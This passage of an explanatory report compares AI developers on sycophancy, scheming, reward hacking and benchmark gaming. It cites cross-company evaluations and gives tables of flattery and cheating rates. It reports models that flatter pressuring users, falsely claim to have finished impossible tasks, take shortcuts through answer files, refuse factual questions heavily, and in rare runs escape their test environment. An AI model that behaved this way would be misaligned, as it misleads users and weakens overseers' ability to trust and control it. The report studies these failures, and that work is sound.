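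| Google | Reinforcement learning on tasks for Gemini; engagement and surveys for YouTube | Held LaMDA back for nearly two years, then hurried to launch Bard | Advertising |
| Meta | "Love" reactions, in a published trial | Let anyone download Llama 4 | Advertising |
| xAI | Unclear, though staff tracked users' active seconds | Fast, with few checks | Subscriptions, and funding through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-trained model, for R1-Zero | Lets anyone download its models | Fees from developers, and money from its founder's hedge fund |

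xAI and Meta come closest to pure deployment-led development. OpenAI has the best-documented use of users' ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that in April 2025, the month of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI also launched GPT-4.1 before publishing its safety report and removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before a release.

Most of the other companies are research-led on some of the three features and deployment-led on others. Google earns most of its money from advertising but kept its chatbot from the public for longer than anyone else. DeepSeek trains like a research laboratory but gives its models away. Anthropic depends on selling its models but has held back the strongest ones. Only Safe Superintelligence is research-led on all three, but cross-company tests leave it out because it had shown no product for outsiders to test by late August 2026.

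### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company except OpenAI's o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

The companies differed most on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, and so made few false statements. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often, and in one test it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also hallucinated more. GPT-4o did better than o3 on that test, although users' approval had shaped it heavily. This is evidence against the explanation that a company with hundreds of millions of users trains its models to answer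 rather than disappoint people.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model breaks its instructions and hides it. It ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. In one, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers", but models from the same company differed a good deal. OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios against its own smaller models, which may have made its models look worse, and it warned against direct comparisons.

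### Sycophancy rankings

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers more companies. A simulated user pressured eight models over five messages, for example to justify manipulating the results of an A/B test. Another model then judged whether the replies had given in or flattered the user. The table shows how often each model failed across about 390 conversations, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to put accuracy first.

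| Model | Developer | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 26.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 42.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 49.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 55.1% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 59.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 64.4% | 7.4% |

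This ranking does not match the division between deployment-led and research-led developers. Grok did best, although xAI had pushed its staff to maximise the time people spent with it. Grok was also the coldest model, failing to respond properly to users' feelings 26.4% of the time in a separate set of conversations, while no other model exceeded 5.5%. The scores of OpenAI's two models differ by 26 points, more than two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst of the eight models, though the company's business hardly changed between the two.

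Changing the instructions made more difference than changing the developer. When the instructions put accuracy first, even the worst model was less sycophantic than Grok had been with ordinary instructions, but Gemini's rate of failing to respond properly to feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote these instructions themselves, so their figures don't describe the companies' own apps.

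Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the apps with the interfaces that programmers use. They asked four models about personal conflicts and measured four behaviours, such as softening deserved criticism. For one measure, they described the same quarrel from each person's side and counted how often the model told both people they were in the right.

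| Model | Sycophantic through the programmers' interface | Sycophantic in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek was the most sycophantic model when tested through the API, and ChatGPT was the most sycophantic in the consumer apps. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in their apps than through the API, which is the best evidence in these comparisons that deployment itself has an effect. The apps' hidden instructions could explain the difference, but Klem and Peters say their study design can't identify the cause. Some of the behaviour they counted as sycophancy may be ordinary tact.

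Rankings also depend on the test. Klem and Peters point to two earlier benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Models from the same developer can also differ. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), Google's Gemini models were sycophantic 11% of the time and its downloadable Gemma models 30%.

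There is less to compare on manipulative design, because the audit by De Freitas and colleagues covered only companion apps and included no research-led developer. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) notes that manipulative features in ordinary websites usually result from deliberate decisions, whereas a chatbot can learn manipulation from training without anyone intending it. Two apps could therefore get the same score even if only one was deliberately designed to manipulate users.

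### Cheating varies most within companies

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from four companies the same long computing jobs, such as finding particular records in a large log file. The models could do the work honestly or take shortcuts, such as using a file that already contained the answers. The table pairs a model from each company with another that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning.

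| Developer | Less reliant model | More reliant model | Cheating rate, less reliant | Cheating rate, more reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o3 | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 3.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | R1-Zero | 0.6% | 13.9% |

The companies barely differ in the first column of rates, but DeepSeek's two models span nearly the whole range. Those two are the best-matched pair because they share the same design and pre-training. They differ in more than reinforcement learning, though, since only V3 learned from example answers. The Anthropic pair is weaker evidence because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the older model, and Anthropic may have reduced cheating since.

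Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 is the most informative way to compare deployment-led and research-led development. GPT-4o became notorious for flattery but rarely cheated here. o3 cheated 13 times as often, yet it was the only model in which Anthropic found no sycophancy. Because both models came from the same company and served the same customers, the training signal can explain their opposite failures more easily than release habits or income can.

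The test environment also had a large effect on cheating. When Thaman restricted access to files and checked each step properly, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many jobs as before.

Grok 4.7 had one of the highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. xAI's models therefore show little flattery but a lot of cheating, the opposite of what one would expect from a deployment-led company. Google's two models had very different cheating rates in the same test.

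These rankings are also unstable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which uses 21 games with planted opportunities to cheat, found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that earlier complaints about cheating by Claude models no longer apply, but Cursor's review of the same model found frequent cheating on a different benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling cheating rates and recommends that researchers state whether the model could read the tests and who decided what counted as cheating.

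### Llama 4 and the public vote

Meta's Llama 4 shows that users' approval can also serve as a research benchmark. When Meta launched the model in April 2025, it advertised a high score from public votes on LM Arena. The score came from a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it launched Llama 4. The site let a few favoured companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor that also enters models, but choosing the best of many scores inflates a ranking regardless of their affiliation.

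Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in charm, picking the top scorer also selects for charm, much as best-of-n selection does with single replies.

Companies can go further and train on the votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LM Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering what people ask, but it doesn't show that the model got better at anything else.

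Meta used the public's votes to compare prototypes before release, as a laboratory uses a test score. A research-led company with no product could do the same and end up with a flattering model. In Meta's case, developers who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking were the most likely to lose out.

### Is China application-led?

AI companies don't divide neatly by country into those that focus on applications and those that focus on the frontier, meaning the most capable models. ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, is American, while Moonshot, a Chinese company, called its technical report on Kimi K3 "Open frontier intelligence". Still, many people think China's AI sector concentrates on applications and America's on the frontier. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which set targets for the use of AI across the economy, gives this view some support. If they are right, deployment-led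 failures should be more common in Chinese models.

The safety data provide little support for the claim. In Pulipaka's test, the three Chinese models were sycophantic in 52% of conversations on average, compared with 44% for the five American ones. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 38-point gap between Grok and Gemini. DeepSeek's figure may also be too high, because the researchers preferred scenarios that a DeepSeek model had already failed.

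*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* found sycophancy rates of 40% for France's Mistral models, 35% for Alibaba's Qwen and 30% for Google's Gemma. All three families can be downloaded, and this group did worse than closed models in general. In Thaman's test of cheating, DeepSeek models had both the highest rate and one of the lowest.

DeepSeek told both sides of a quarrel that they were right in 82% of cases through its API, but in only 43% in its app. To explain this result, Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may favour consistent judgements. Their explanation is hard to accept without more evidence, because both versions come from the same Chinese company.

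### What the public record leaves out

Counting known failures would not settle the matter either. Users, journalists and lawyers find many of the failures in products, while companies usually decide whether to disclose internal ones. Suppose deployment-led and research-led development were equally dangerous, each producing 100 serious failures a year, the first in products and the second inside companies. If the public learned of 80 of the product failures and five of the internal ones, deployment-led development would look 16 times as dangerous.

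Time also complicates the comparison, because models became more capable over the same years in which companies added tests for sycophancy and cheating. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* reports that, among the 12 models with LM Arena scores, which it used to measure capability, the more capable ones were less sycophantic. A company with stronger models could therefore look more honest regardless of how it works. LM Arena scores reflect public preference, so this result is also some evidence against the idea that flattery always makes a model more popular.

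Companies also change course, so a label that fits a company one year may be misleading the next. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and was training on users' choices a few years later. Google held LaMDA back, then announced Bard a little over two months after ChatGPT's launch.

Published research could make up for some of this, but little of it concerns AI in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas of real-world use such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

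After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted six company papers on behavioural risks such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. They think companies have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales or help somebody sue them.

The universities did only slightly better, at 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Lack of data is probably another reason, because outsiders can't see how people use these products. The count relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some papers, and it ended a month before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Sycophancy research has since grown. A review cited by Klem and Peters covers 113 studies, but 96% of them tested models mainly through the API, which most of the public never uses.

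### A study that could settle the question

A good experiment would vary the training signal and the release separately. Researchers could start with one pre-trained model and make four versions.

| | Kept in the laboratory | Released and updated weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on approval | Volunteers rate replies in supervised sessions | Similar volunteers rate replies in daily use |
| Trained on tests | Programs mark the answers | Programs mark the answers |

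Researchers would then measure flattery over long conversations and cheating on tasks with planted shortcuts. If the training signal determines how a model fails, both versions trained on approval should flatter people and both trained on tests should cheat, wherever they are used. If release itself matters, the two versions trained on the same signal should come to differ. To test whether haste is the explanation, researchers could give some teams a month to review each update and others a day.

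Talking to the models would cost less than training them, since about 1,250 conversations per version would usually be enough to tell a flattery rate of 25% from one of 30%. But two training runs with the same settings can turn out differently by chance, so the researchers would need to train each version several times, which they could probably afford only with small models. They would also need to protect the volunteers, since some might become attached to a flattering chatbot or follow its advice.

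Nobody can assign a company its source of income at random. Researchers could instead watch what happens when one company changes its methods and another does not:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose company A starts training on users' ratings and its models' sycophancy rises from 30% to 42%, while company B changes nothing and its models' sycophancy falls from 35% to 33%. The estimated effect of the training is 12 − (−2), or 14 percentage points. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of whatever influenced both companies, such as general progress in AI. The estimate would still be wrong if A had changed something else at the same time, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

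Comparing developers directly requires records that companies now keep private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes tiered access. Approved academics would get limited samples, auditors bound by confidentiality would get more, and regulators could demand records. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection in return. The proposal concerns products in use, so it would have to be extended to internal models, including their near misses and the number of hours they ran.

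Such records matter most for rare and severe failures, which an experiment would probably miss. Anthropic's models escaped their test environment in about one run in 47,000. At that rate, researchers would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one escape, and many more to tell whether one way of working made escapes more likely.
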